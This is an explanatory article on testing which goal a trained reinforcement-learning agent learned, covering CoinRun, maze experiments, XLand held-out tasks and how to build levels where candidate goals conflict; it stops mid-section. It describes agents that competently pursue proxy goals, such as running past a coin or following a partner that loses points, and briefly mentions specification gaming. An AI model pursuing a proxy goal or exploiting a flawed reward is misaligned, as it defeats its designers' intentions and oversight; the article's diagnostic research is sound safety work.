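# Diagnosing which goal an agent learned by testing it on tasks where candidate goals conflict

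## Why success in training leaves the learned goal open

Goal diagnosis in reinforcement learning means watching a trained agent act to try to work out which goal it learned. An agent can earn a perfect score in training while pursuing a goal its designers didn't intend, as long as that goal and the intended one coincide in every situation it meets. Researchers therefore put the trained agent into new situations where the possible goals conflict, and observe what it does. Most of this work uses small video games and simulated worlds, where a researcher can move one object and leave everything else unchanged.

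### Reward, return and policy

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment. At each time step, it observes the environment's state (its position in a maze, say, or the pixels of a game screen), takes an action such as left, right or jump, and receives a number called the reward. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) gives the example of a maze in which designers might subtract 1 point per step to encourage short routes, or give 100 points for finding the goal and subtract 10 for hitting an obstacle. An episode is one run from a starting position to an end point.

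The rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does is its policy. In the systems discussed here the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network so as to raise the return, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly a reward loses value with delay. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to a return of 10. An optimal policy gets the highest possible expected return, and a policy's regret is how far its expected return falls below that.

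Designers choose a reward function rather than writing a goal into the agent. They rely on what Santana calls the reward hypothesis, the idea that they can express a goal as a reward for the agent to maximise. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, point out that once training stops, the agent's actions no longer depend on the training objective. They depend on the network, which the reward helped to shape but no longer affects.

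A task, or level, is one world layout with its starting conditions. An agent trained on a handful of fixed levels may memorise them, so researchers usually have a program generate the levels, which is called procedural generation. The best-known collection of games with procedurally generated levels is Procgen, a set of 16 that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) built to measure how well agents generalise, described in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. In Procgen, an algorithm chooses each level's layout, its artwork, and where and when objects and enemies appear, and the supply of levels is close to endless. Researchers can also reserve some tasks, called held-out tasks, for testing only.

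A policy that copes with thousands of new levels has learned how to move around in the game, but it may not have learned the game's intended goal.

### One run to the right, three possible goals

In CoinRun, a Procgen platform game, the agent starts at the left of the level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on a version where the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall, and reaching the coin ended the episode.

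We can write three different reward functions for that version. The first gives 10 points for touching the coin, the second for arriving at the right-hand end, and the third for reaching the wall. We treat the coin, the end and the wall as a single spot, and set γ at 0.99. In a level where the quickest safe route takes 20 steps, a policy that follows it earns 10 × 0.99¹⁹, or about 8.3, under all three functions, because it reaches the coin, the end and the wall at the same moment. A slower policy that takes 40 steps earns about 6.8 under each function, and one that dies on the way earns nothing under any of them.

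So the three rules rank all policies identically, and the best policy for one is the best for all. Generating a million more levels changes nothing as long as the coin stays put. If the coin moves to a ledge halfway along, the scores finally differ: a policy that runs past it to the end still earns 8.3 under the second rule and gets zero under the first. (When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, their agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end.)

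The intended goal is the one the designers wanted the agent to learn and expressed in the training reward, here reaching the coin. A proxy goal is a different goal that earned about the same reward in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a goal whose best behaviour resembles the best behaviour for the true goal in most training situations but differs radically in some new ones. Any goal that fits what the agent has done so far, intended or proxy, is a candidate goal. Before anyone moves the coin, all three rules above are equally valid candidates, even touching a wall, which may seem an odd goal for an agent to have.

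The behavioural objective is the goal that best describes what the agent does. The term comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who define it as whatever a perfect form of inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward function from observed behaviour) would recover. It describes only the agent's behaviour, not its internal workings. They acknowledge that this makes the term a little too easy to apply, since even a bottle cap has the behavioural objective of behaving like a bottle cap. The term is useful only where a short description such as "go to the right-hand end" predicts behaviour across many situations.

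A proxy can survive training even if it doesn't match the intended goal perfectly. Suppose 1 level in 100 has the coin somewhere else, and scale returns so that they run from 0 to 1. A policy that plays the other 99 levels flawlessly and scores nothing on the odd one has an average regret of at most 0.01. Real training rarely reaches the exact best policy, so if it stops within 0.01 of the best, it can stop at this one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved more generally that when the share of levels that penalise the proxy is no larger than the margin of error in training, some policy that follows the proxy counts as good enough. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but whether training reaches it depends on what is easy for the network to learn.

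*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a grid world where an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields protect the agent but earn no points. One agent was trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present and collecting shields is sensible, and then tested for 200 steps. During the test it often destroyed every monster but kept collecting shields. It collected more shields and ate fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. Training had given it enough information to tell the goals apart, since apples had earned points and shields never had, but favouring shields had worked well for 25 steps. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which were long enough for it to encounter a world without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step episodes.

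### Going wrong competently

In goal misgeneralization, an agent acts competently in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. In a capability failure, which is more familiar, the agent can no longer act competently at all.

Shah and colleagues produced both a capability failure and a goal failure in the same agent. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in a hidden correct order, in a three-dimensional world where an expert bot showed the way. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it smoothly around every obstacle and kept losing points, even though it could observe its own rewards. Its skills were intact, but its goal seemed to be to follow the partner. This second failure was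 also worse by the designers' measure, because the agent got a large negative score, whereas one that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1.

CoinRun agents can also fail by playing incompetently. In slides for a conference talk, Langosco and colleagues cause this kind of capability failure just by changing the contrast of the image.

People can usually tell the two apart by eye in these games, but Langosco and colleagues also offer a criterion, borrowed from earlier work by Laurent Orseau and others. It compares two probabilities for the path τ that the agent followed in the new environment. The first, p_agt(τ), is the probability of the path if it came from something pursuing one of a range of possible reward functions. The second, p_dev(τ), is its probability if it came from a "device", a fixed rule with no goal. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if its reward in the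 new environment is low and, on average over its paths, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

They tested this in a small grid world. A policy that went to where the target used to be was rated goal-directed with probability 0.9999. A policy that had memorised one route, and got stuck when it started elsewhere, scored 0.07. A policy that reached the target wherever it was also scored 0.9999, so the definition needs its clause about low reward to exclude it. The calculation works there because the candidate goals are just the squares of the grid. They say it soon becomes intractable in larger worlds, so for the Procgen games they instead proposed a plausible proxy and checked the behaviour against it.

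Shah and colleagues add to this definition the requirement that the agent be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting. Without it, an agent that could not reach the coin and wandered purposefully to the wall would count as having the wrong goal. Their version seems better for diagnosis, but it requires the tester to establish what the agent is able to do, and "able" is hard to define for a neural network. They provisionally define a network as able to do a task if a little further tuning would make it do the task well.

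A third problem, reward misspecification, can produce behaviour that looks the same. Here the reward itself is wrong, so the agent scores highly while doing something unwelcome. When the agent exploits the flaw, researchers call it specification gaming. If the designers of CoinRun had wanted the agent to collect coins but rewarded it for reaching the right-hand end, an agent that ran past a coin would be doing what it was rewarded for, and the remedy would be to fix the reward. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is right throughout, and the agent scores badly on it in the new situation. Scoring the new behaviour with the old reward function therefore distinguishes the two problems.

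### Two conditions

Langosco and colleagues give two conditions that must hold before goal misgeneralization can occur.

1. The training environment must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills. Otherwise it tends to memorise action sequences, which fall apart in a new place.
2. There must be a proxy that tracks the intended reward in training and comes apart from it in the new environment.

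They say both conditions are easy to meet, since any serious application needs varied training and complicated environments contain many things that correlate with success. The conditions are not sufficient, because an agent trained under them may still learn the intended goal. They expect a proxy to have the advantage when it is easier to learn, either because it rests on simpler features than the intended goal or because it brings reward more often along the way. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced people who care more about food and love than about their number of descendants.

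Procedural generation in CoinRun varied the layouts and enemies widely, but not the position of the coin. This variety made the agent more skilful without reducing the ambiguity about its goal.

### From forum posts to experiments

People were arguing about this problem before anyone had demonstrated it. Langosco and colleagues trace the public discussion to at least 2016, much of it outside academic journals. Hubinger and colleagues settled the vocabulary in June 2019, in a paper mainly about networks that themselves search for good actions according to an internal objective. They used "inner alignment" for the task of matching that internal objective to the training objective, and "outer alignment" for the task of choosing a training objective that captures what people want.

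Two months later Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, argued that robustness in new situations has two dimensions, one for capabilities and one for alignment, and that more of the first is not good without the second. He conceded that neither had an obvious measure. Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, called the two "capability robustness" and "objective robustness". He defined objective robustness by behaviour, so that it applied whether or not the network ran an internal search. One reader of the post did not understand what it meant to perform "well" on a behavioural objective, and a reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter expected no clear divide between the two kinds of robustness.

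By September 2019, designs were circulating for an experiment that would train an agent where several simple objectives explain the reward equally well, then test it where those objectives conflict. A group that met through the AI Safety Camp, a research programme, ran the experiment and posted its results in June 2021 under the name "objective robustness failures". These results became the 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues, the first demonstration of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning. They took the term "goal misgeneralization" from Shah's group.

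An earlier example from Hubinger and colleagues outlines such a test. An agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. The two goals conflict in a maze with a blue door and some red objects that are not doors. There, the agent may go to the door, go to a red object, or wander without reaching either. Success in a thousand unfamiliar mazes where every door is red and nothing else is would show only that the agent can find its way, because both goals would still lead it to the doors.

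## What makes a task tell two goals apart

Abdel Sadek and colleagues generalized the idea behind the blue-door maze into definitions that classify levels for any pair of goals. They wrote these definitions for training, but testing which goal a finished agent has requires a stricter condition.

### Distinguishing and non-distinguishing levels

In a given level, V_I(π) is the expected return of a policy π when the reward comes from the intended goal, and V_P(π) is its expected return when the reward comes from a proxy goal. A policy is proxy-optimal in that level if no other policy has a higher V_P.

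The level is non-distinguishing if every proxy-optimal policy is also optimal for the intended goal. It is possibly C-distinguishing, for a chosen number C of zero or more, if some proxy-optimal policy π has

max V_I − V_I(π) > C

where max V_I is the best return any policy can get there under the intended goal. The left-hand side is the policy's regret, so C sets how costly it must be to pursue the proxy before the level counts. At C = 0 every level falls into one class or the other. With a larger C some levels fall into neither, because pursuing the proxy costs something there, but not enough.

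### Four mazes

Suppose the intended goal for a mouse in a maze is to reach the cheese, and the proxy is to reach the top-left corner. With a discount factor of 0.9, reaching the cheese on step k gives a return of 0.9ᵏ under the intended goal. Reaching the corner gives a return in the same way under the proxy, but only for the first arrival. (The formula for return given earlier would make the power k − 1, which scales every figure below by the same amount and changes none of the comparisons.) The corner is always six steps from the start, and for now the episode continues after the mouse eats the cheese.

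| Where the cheese is | Best possible return for cheese | Lowest cheese return of an optimal corner-seeker | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the corner | 0.53 | 0.53 | Non-distinguishing |
| Six steps from the start, in the opposite direction | 0.53 | 0 | Possibly C-distinguishing for any C below 0.53 |
| Three steps along the only shortest path to the corner | 0.73 | 0.73 | Non-distinguishing |
| Three steps along one of two shortest paths to the corner | 0.73 | 0 | Possibly C-distinguishing for any C below 0.73 |

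With the cheese in the opposite direction, a mouse that goes to the corner and stays there never eats, so its regret is the full 0.9⁶, or 0.53. A mouse that visits the corner and then walks the twelve steps to the cheese does just as well under the corner goal, but it eats on step 18, earns 0.15 and has a regret of 0.38. So any policy that is optimal for the corner goal has a regret of at least 0.38 in this maze.

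When the cheese lies on the only shortest path to the corner, every optimal corner-seeking mouse reaches the cheese on step 3, as early as any mouse could. Seeking the corner therefore doesn't delay reaching the cheese, even though the two are in different places.

When two paths to the corner are equally short, the corner goal gives no reason to prefer either, so the regret depends on which one the agent takes. A corner-seeker that always takes the path with the cheese has a regret of 0, one that always takes the other and stays in the corner has a regret of 0.73, and one that picks at random averages about 0.36. The definition includes the word "possibly" because some proxy-optimal policy does badly, but the agent under test may be following a different one.

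Whether a level distinguishes the two goals depends on when the episode ends. In the maze that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, eating the cheese ends the episode, so a level with cheese on the only shortest path to the corner becomes distinguishing. If a longer route avoids the cheese, a corner-seeker takes it and misses the cheese. If there is no such route, no policy can reach the corner, so they all score zero under the corner goal, including those that never touch the cheese.

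Conversely, if walls seal off the cheese, no policy can earn reward under the intended goal, so the level is non-distinguishing however far the cheese is from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues place walls at random, and the mouse can't reach the cheese in about 7% of the levels from their generator of distinguishing levels. They count a level as distinguishing whenever the cheese is away from the corner, which they call approximately correct. The error does little harm in training, since the agent learns nothing from an impossible level. A tester should discard such levels, because they would otherwise look like cases where the mouse ignored the cheese.

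The distance to the cheese also matters. If the cheese is 30 steps away, the best possible return is only 0.9³⁰, or about 0.04. With C set at 0.05, such a maze therefore belongs to neither class if the corner-seeker can miss the cheese.

Some pairs of goals differ only in degree. In another environment from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the mouse earns reward for opening chests, each of which uses up a key, while the proxy goal also rewards collecting keys. Both goals require keys, but they differ in how long a detour a key is worth. The researchers treat levels with 3 keys and 10 chests as roughly non-distinguishing and levels with 10 keys and 3 chests as mostly distinguishing. But if all ten keys lie on the shortest route through the chests, a mouse pursuing the proxy loses nothing by collecting them all.

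### Why the two goals play unequal parts

In the maze with the cheese on the only shortest path, suppose the episode continues after the mouse eats the cheese, and we swap the labels so that the corner is the intended goal and the cheese is the proxy. A mouse that eats the cheese and then stops is now optimal for the proxy, but it earns none of the 0.53 available for the corner. The level now distinguishes the two goals, although the maze and the goals are the same.

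Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately made the definition asymmetric because they wanted to know whether training in a level would discourage a policy from pursuing the proxy at the expense of the intended goal. If every corner-optimal policy in a level is also cheese-optimal, the cheese reward never discourages corner-seeking there, even if other policies are cheese-optimal too. Their question is the right one for choosing training levels, which they go on to do.

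This is the wrong question for testing a finished agent. In the same maze, a mouse that eats the cheese and stops is evidently not after the corner. If it runs over the cheese and on to the corner, the tester learns nothing, because that path is optimal for both goals. A level that is useless for training against a proxy can therefore still, with luck, reveal something in a test. Conversely, the maze with two shortest paths counts as distinguishing but may reveal nothing, because the mouse can take the path with the cheese and continue to the corner, which is also optimal for both goals.

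### The stricter condition

Let A and B be the two candidate goals, and let an outcome be whatever the tester records about a run, such as the whole path or just the first object reached. Let O_A be the set of outcomes that an agent pursuing A perfectly could produce, and O_B the same for B. If the observed outcome is in O_A but not in O_B, the tester can reject B, because an agent pursuing B perfectly could not have produced it. Likewise, an outcome only in O_B counts against A. An outcome in both sets rules out neither goal, and an outcome in neither set means the agent is pursuing something else or has made a mistake.

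For every successful run to exclude one of the goals, no outcome can be in both sets:

O_A ∩ O_B = ∅

This condition requires that no outcome be optimal under both goals, so it is symmetric in A and B. It is stronger than the definition of a distinguishing level at C = 0, because it requires every proxy-optimal policy to be suboptimal under the other goal, while that definition requires only one.

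If the episode continues after the mouse eats the cheese, only one of the four mazes passes, the one with the cheese in the opposite direction from the corner, since the mouse can't be in both places on step 6. If eating the cheese ends the episode, the maze with two shortest paths also passes, because a perfect cheese-seeker finishes on step 3 without reaching the corner, and a perfect corner-seeker has to take the other path. A wall between the cheese and the corner would have the same effect without changing the rules.

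In *Goal Recognition Design*, a paper on automated planning, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) asked how to alter an environment so that anyone acting in it reveals their goal as early as possible. Their related measure, "worst-case distinctiveness", is the largest number of steps an agent can take along an optimal path without revealing its goal. For a pair of goals, *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) defines it as the longest opening sequence of moves found in plans for both, and gives an example where an agent can move up four times before its goal is clear. In a grid from *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents* (Kasumba, Yu and colleagues, 2024), the shortest paths to the two goals don't overlap, so the first move reveals the goal and the measure is 0.

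The maze with the cheese in the opposite direction also scores 0. The maze with two shortest paths scores 3, because in the worst case the mouse takes the path with the cheese. A low score is useful with clumsy agents, because if a mouse gets stuck after two moves, the tester still knows which way it was heading, provided the paths had already split. But goal recognition usually assumes a known list of goals and an agent that plans well. Kasumba and colleagues relax the second assumption by including a model of the agent's imperfect behaviour in the calculation, though a tester rarely has such a model for a newly trained network.

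### Building a fair test

A level where the candidate goals conflict can still be a poor test. The agent must be able to perceive both options and reach either with similar effort, and it must not be able to get both at once. The tester must also decide in advance what counts as choosing each option.

Researchers can easily misjudge what an agent sees, because the network often receives a much coarser image than they do. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line to see whether it followed colour or shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) tried to reproduce this in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They noticed that shrinking the image from 512 × 512 pixels to the agent's 64 × 64 made the lines disappear about half the time and the gems only about 20% of the time, so an agent that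 went to the gem might not have seen the line. The gem was also a slightly different yellow from the training line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew both objects in pure colours and fixed the maze at 5 × 5. The first agent they trained after these changes still preferred the gem, which showed that visibility alone doesn't explain the original result.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a maze where the proxy goal is a dish, and made the dish more prominent than the cheese in the mouse's observations. One layer shows where the cheese is, and six identical layers show where the dish is, to encourage the network to learn to pursue the dish. This helps produce goal misgeneralization for study, but a fair choice between two objects requires them to be equally prominent.

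The distance to each goal matters because an agent may value both. Suppose it values the cheese at 1 and the corner at 0.5, and the episode ends when it reaches either one. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, it will go to the corner whenever the corner is at least seven steps nearer, since 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. A tester who used only such mazes would wrongly conclude that the agent valued the corner more.

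Matching the path lengths may not be enough. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini and colleagues (2023) studied a mouse trained with the cheese always in a region at the top right. They examined its behavior at the "decision square", where the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner split. An online write-up under the same title lists three distances that seemed to influence the mouse's choice: from the decision square to the cheese, from the decision square to the corner, and from the cheese to the corner. The last is not part of the walking distance to either one. Varying the layout over many runs is safer than relying on a single balanced maze. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) run 100 episodes for each pair of objects in mazes with random walls, discarding any maze that has a sealed-off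 square.

In some mazes the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so there is no decision square where the mouse must choose between them. Objects in corridors can also remove the choice. Langosco and colleagues didn't count runs in which the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek changed the maze generator to make no dead ends, so that the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other, and they let either object end the episode. A competent agent still sometimes steps on the wrong object by accident, and they measured how often.

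Scoring an agent by its return under the intended goal can hide which goal it learned. Suppose the discount factor in the earlier maze, where the cheese is in the opposite direction from the corner, is raised to 0.999, the value Abdel Sadek and colleagues used in training. A mouse that goes straight to the cheese gets a return of 0.994, and one that visits the corner first and eats on step 18 gets 0.982. Their scores differ by only about 0.01, even though they made opposite choices.

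Ramanauskas and Şimşek avoid this by recording which object the agent reaches first, as do Brown and Young. Brown and Young also record a third outcome, "neither", if the agent reaches no object within 200 steps. Suppose an agent reaches the cross in 10 runs out of 100, the ring in 5, and neither in 85. Without the third outcome, the agent would appear to prefer crosses two to one, even though it usually reached neither object.

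Testers also need a rule for what counts as reaching a location. "The corner" could mean the last square or a region around it, and Mini and colleagues measured distances to both the top-right square and the 5 × 5 block that contains it. If a mouse stops two squares short, a tester who hasn't set a rule beforehand can count the run as reaching the corner or as missing it.

### Excluding the intended goal and naming the proxy

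A level can separate some pairs of goals but not others. Moving the coin in CoinRun separates it from the end wall and the right-hand end of the level, but the wall is still at that end, so an agent that runs past the coin could be pursuing either. To separate these two goals, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. An agent whose goal is to reach the wall should stop there or come back after passing through it, while one whose goal is to move right should keep going.

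How much it matters to identify the proxy goal depends on what the diagnosis is for. To decide whether an agent needs more training, it may be enough to know that it isn't pursuing the intended goal. The training methods that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested don't require identifying the proxy either, because they look for levels where regret under the intended goal is high. Predicting what the agent will do somewhere new is harder, because its behavior can depend on which proxy it learned. In a level with a wall halfway along, an agent whose goal is to reach a wall may stop there, while one whose goal is to move right will try to get over it.

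On its own, a low score on the intended goal doesn't identify the goal an agent learned, or even rule out a capability failure. So Abdel Sadek and colleagues also scored their mice on reaching the corner, a reward not used in training. Where the mice did badly at finding cheese, they did well at reaching the corner, so they could still navigate. In the maze with keys and chests, where a proxy was harder to identify, the researchers reported how many keys the mouse was carrying. The distinguishing levels of that maze have at most three chests within reach, so a mouse with more than three keys is carrying some it can't use.

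A high corner score still fits more than one goal. A mouse that moves up and left whenever it can will reach the top-left corner of most open mazes, and so will a mouse that is looking for that corner. To tell them apart, a tester could build a maze where moving up and left leads to a dead end and the only route to the corner starts down and to the right.

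## Held-out tasks in generated 3D worlds

The intended goal in CoinRun is always the coin, and the agent must learn this from the reward alone. In XLand, a family of three-dimensional games made by the AI company DeepMind, the goal changes from task to task, and the agent sees a description of it at every step. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents on these games and tested them on thousands of held-out tasks. A tester wants to know whether such an agent pursues the described goal or something that usually accompanies it.

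### A world, a game and other players

An XLand task combines a world, a game and a set of co-players. The world is the initial layout: floors at several heights joined by ramps, objects that players can carry, and the players' starting positions. The objects are black, purple or yellow cubes, spheres, pyramids or slabs. The game gives each player a goal. The co-players are the policies that control the other one or two players. Every player also has a gadget, which either freezes an object in place for five seconds or makes an object or player vanish for three.

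Goals consist of predicates, statements that are true or false at a given moment. XLand has four relations ("near", "on", "see" and "hold"), and combining them with the objects, players and coloured floors gives 212 basic predicates. One is "hold the purple sphere", which is true while the player is carrying it. A goal joins predicates with "and", "or" and "not", for instance "hold the purple sphere and be near the yellow cube, or see the opponent". Stooke and colleagues call each of the alternatives separated by "or" an option.

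If φᵢⱼ is 1 when predicate j of option i is true and 0 when it is false, the reward at each time step is

r = maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ

The minimum is 1 only if every predicate in the option is true, and the maximum is 1 if at least one option is true. So a player earns 1 point for every step at which its goal is true, no matter how many options it satisfies at once, up to 900 points in a two-minute episode.

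The agent sees a small first-person image of the world and its own goal in coded form, but not the other players' goals. Its policy never receives the reward, so the agent has to judge from the image whether its goal is currently met.

### How far apart two goals are

Stooke and colleagues wanted to show that XLand's games vary gradually, and for that they needed a measure of distance between goals. They list every combination of true and false that the predicates can take, and each combination is a predicate state. The distance between goals A and B is the share of predicate states that one goal rewards and the other doesn't:

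distance(A, B) = (number of predicate states where r_A ≠ r_B) / (number of predicate states)

Two goals that always give the same reward are at distance 0, and a goal and its negation are at distance 1.

Suppose A is "be near the yellow sphere" and B is "be near the yellow pyramid". The player can be near neither object, only the sphere, only the pyramid, or both, which gives four predicate states. The rewards differ in the two states where the player is near only one object, so the distance is 0.5.

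If the sphere and the pyramid are side by side at the end of a corridor, a player with either goal walks down the corridor, stays there and collects reward under both. The behaviour is practically the same, as it was with the coin and the wall. If the objects are at opposite ends of a hall, players with different goals move in different directions from the first step. The distance between the goals is 0.5, half the scale, in both worlds, because it depends only on the goals.

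Two goals can be at the maximum distance of 1 and still not require different behavior. For example, "The purple sphere is on the orange floor" and its negation are at distance 1, but if the sphere sits on a ledge that no player can reach or affect, players can't change either reward, so every policy is optimal for both goals.

Conversely, goals at a small distance can require very different behaviour. Suppose goals A and B each require three predicates to be true together, with none in common, and all 64 combinations of the six predicates can occur. Each goal gives reward in 8 of these states, and they overlap in 1. That leaves 14 states where only one goal gives reward, so the distance is 14/64, or about 0.22. Yet A might require gathering black objects at one end of the world, and B gathering purple ones at the other.

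The measure also gives every predicate state the same weight, however hard it is to bring about. In one puzzle, the agent had to put a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one without putting them near each other. That is one predicate state out of eight, but very few physical arrangements satisfy it, and they are essentially lines with the purple cube in the middle. The agent shuffled the cubes for about 50 seconds before it found one. Stooke and colleagues note that the share of physical states that earn reward is far smaller in this puzzle than the share of predicate states that do.

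None of this matters for the distance's original purpose, which was to prove that a small change to a goal has only a limited effect on properties of the game, such as how competitive it is. But a tester can't use the distance in place of the condition O_A ∩ O_B = ∅, which has to hold in a particular world.

### What the held-out sets exclude

The test games have at most three options per goal and at most three predicates per option. Stooke and colleagues sampled them evenly across bands of competitiveness (how often one player earns reward while another doesn't) and balance (whether one player has a built-in advantage). The test worlds range from simple to complex, and each contains 12 objects, one of every colour and shape. This gave 1,678 world-game pairs. They combined each pair with 7 co-players, including one that stands still, one that acts at random and several trained agents, for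 a total of 11,746 test tasks.

A validation set of 2,900 world-game pairs, made in the same way, helped steer training by determining which agents were replaced by better-performing ones. The main text describes excluding from this set any game or world within a certain distance of the test set. An appendix gives a simpler rule. The researchers made a collection of games, no two of which were the same even after swapping the objects' colours, and divided it between the test and validation sets. During training, they rejected any new game that matched one of these, again allowing for swapped colours, and any world that matched a test or validation world. Under this rule, a training game could differ from a test game by only one predicate.

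They also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including versions of capture the flag and hide and seek, and kept these out of training too. Many are situations the generator would produce very rarely or never.

The final agent earned some reward in 95% of the test tasks, and in all of them after the researchers removed the impossible ones. They also scored it relative to the best mixture of agents they had trained, so a score can exceed 100%. Its median score was 112%, and its tenth-percentile score was 82%.

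Results this good exclude any simple goal that ignores the description. An agent that always went for purple objects would earn little when its goal was to hold the yellow cube, and one that had memorised routes would be lost in a new world. Goals that follow the description imperfectly are harder to exclude. An agent that read only the first option of each goal, for example, would earn reward in most of the tasks where it could achieve that option. (The actual agent was more flexible, at least in one episode that the researchers describe. It was taking a black pyramid to the orange floor, which was one option, when it glimpsed a yellow sphere and put the pyramid next to that instead, which was another.)

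Earning some reward in a task is particularly weak evidence of which goal an agent learned. For the first two rounds of training, Stooke and colleagues rewarded agents for making the goal true, then false, then true again, and so on, because this encouraged them to explore. An agent rewarded for switching the goal on and off in this way still earned some reward in 91% of the test tasks, only four percentage points fewer than the final agent. The difference is clearer in this agent's full scores, which had a median of 79% and a tenth percentile of 23%.

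The test set also lacks any variation that the generator doesn't produce, since training and test tasks come from much the same process. CoinRun levels have the same problem as long as the coin is always at the end of the level. XLand's generator varies tasks far more, so it probably leaves fewer such coincidences, but sampling evenly by competitiveness or number of options doesn't reveal the ones that remain.

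Two of the hand-written tasks come close to separating candidate goals. In both, the agent starts with a yellow cube visible on its left and a black cube on its right, and must take a path that hides them from view. The target is the black cube in one task and the yellow cube in the other. An agent that always preferred black, or always went right, should fail one of them. The agent succeeded at both, but success here means only that it earned some reward at some point. If the paths allow it to turn back, it could have visited the wrong cube first. Recording which cube it reached first would show whether this happened.

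### Changing the goal, avoiding a fight and playing Chicken

Stooke and colleagues ran several further probes of the agent's behaviour, and three of them come closer to testing its goals.

In training, the displayed goal never changed during an episode. To test what would happen if it did, the researchers took 500 test tasks with single-predicate goals, made the co-players stand still and lengthened the episodes by half. The agent saw one goal for the first 450 steps and a different one for the remaining 900. Only those 900 steps counted towards the score. The agent scored almost the same as it did when the researchers wiped its memory at the moment the goal changed.

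This is good evidence that the agent doesn't commit to the first goal it sees. An agent that did would still earn reward in worlds where the old and new goals happened to coincide, but it probably couldn't keep up over 500 tasks. The network's design makes the result less surprising. The goal description enters after the memory, so the memory records what the agent has seen and done without receiving the goal. The researchers suggest this may be why the agent adapts so easily. The probe can't detect a consistent misreading of the descriptions. If the agent treated "near" as "touching", it would do so both before and after the change.

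Another probe tested whether agents avoid conflict. One player's goal was to put either the purple sphere or the yellow sphere on the orange floor. The other player's goal was to put the yellow sphere on the grey floor, so the first player could avoid conflict by choosing the purple sphere. The spheres were equally far away and all the target floors were in view, so neither distance nor the need to explore favoured one sphere over the other.

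The researchers saved 13 copies of the agent during its final round of training, 10 billion steps apart, and played every copy against itself and every other copy for 1,000 episodes per pairing. When copies played against themselves, the later ones avoided conflict more often, although this didn't necessarily earn them higher scores. The earliest copy kept contesting the yellow sphere against later copies, and it scored lower against more experienced opponents.

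Because the distances were equal, the agents can't simply have been taking the nearest sphere. But yellow was the contested colour in every episode, and all the episodes used the same world, so the results would look the same if the agent had gradually developed a preference for purple, or for the side where the purple sphere was. The agent also can't see its opponent's goal, so it can't know at the first step which sphere the opponent is after. To find out, it would have to learn to wait and watch.

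Swapping the colours in half the episodes would test for a colour preference, and adding episodes with a motionless opponent would show whether the opponent affects the agent's behaviour. Even if the agent really is avoiding the opponent, it might be avoiding other players in general or only the loss of reward. These two explanations would predict different choices in a world where the contested sphere was much easier to deliver.

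The last of these probes used Chicken, a game in which each player does best by pushing ahead while the other gives way, but both do badly if neither gives way. In XLand's version, two players who cooperate get 1 each. A player who dominates a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator still gets 1. If both try to dominate, both get 0.

XLand caps reward at 1 per step, so the researchers represented these payoffs by the number of options for earning it. Dominating has two options. Both require a player to see a yellow pyramid while the opponent doesn't, and each adds a different condition about other objects. The two players can't both dominate at once. Cooperating has one option, which requires the opponent to see the pyramid. A player who dominates has two ways to earn a point but never earns two points at once, so the temptation to dominate is weaker than in the original game.

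The same 13 copies played each other in 1,000 worlds. Agents dominated more when they faced copies from early in training. When they faced themselves, later copies cooperated more than earlier ones. These results are evidence against the agents having a fixed habit of cooperating or dominating regardless of partner. The researchers' explanation is that cooperation needs two capable players.

The results would also fit a growing preference for cooperation or a change in what is possible. An agent can easily dominate an unskilled opponent that wanders about without looking at the pyramid, perhaps even by accident, but it will struggle to keep a skilled one away from the pyramid. To tell these explanations apart, a tester would have to record what each player attempted as well as which option came true.

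The first player can satisfy its displayed goal with either sphere in the conflict probe, and by either cooperating or dominating in the Chicken probe. The probes therefore show which rewarded option an agent prefers. Neither could detect an agent abandoning the displayed goal for a proxy, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin.

### A partner who goes the wrong way

The sphere-visiting agent tested by Shah and colleagues faced a real conflict of this kind. Unlike the XLand agent, it saw its past rewards but no description of its goal. Another team had built it to study how agents learn from one another, so this was one of the few cases of goal misgeneralization that nobody had set out to produce.

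In training, the correct order of the spheres changed at random from episode to episode. The expert partner was only sometimes present and might disappear partway through an episode. The agent learned to follow the partner, remember the order and carry on alone.

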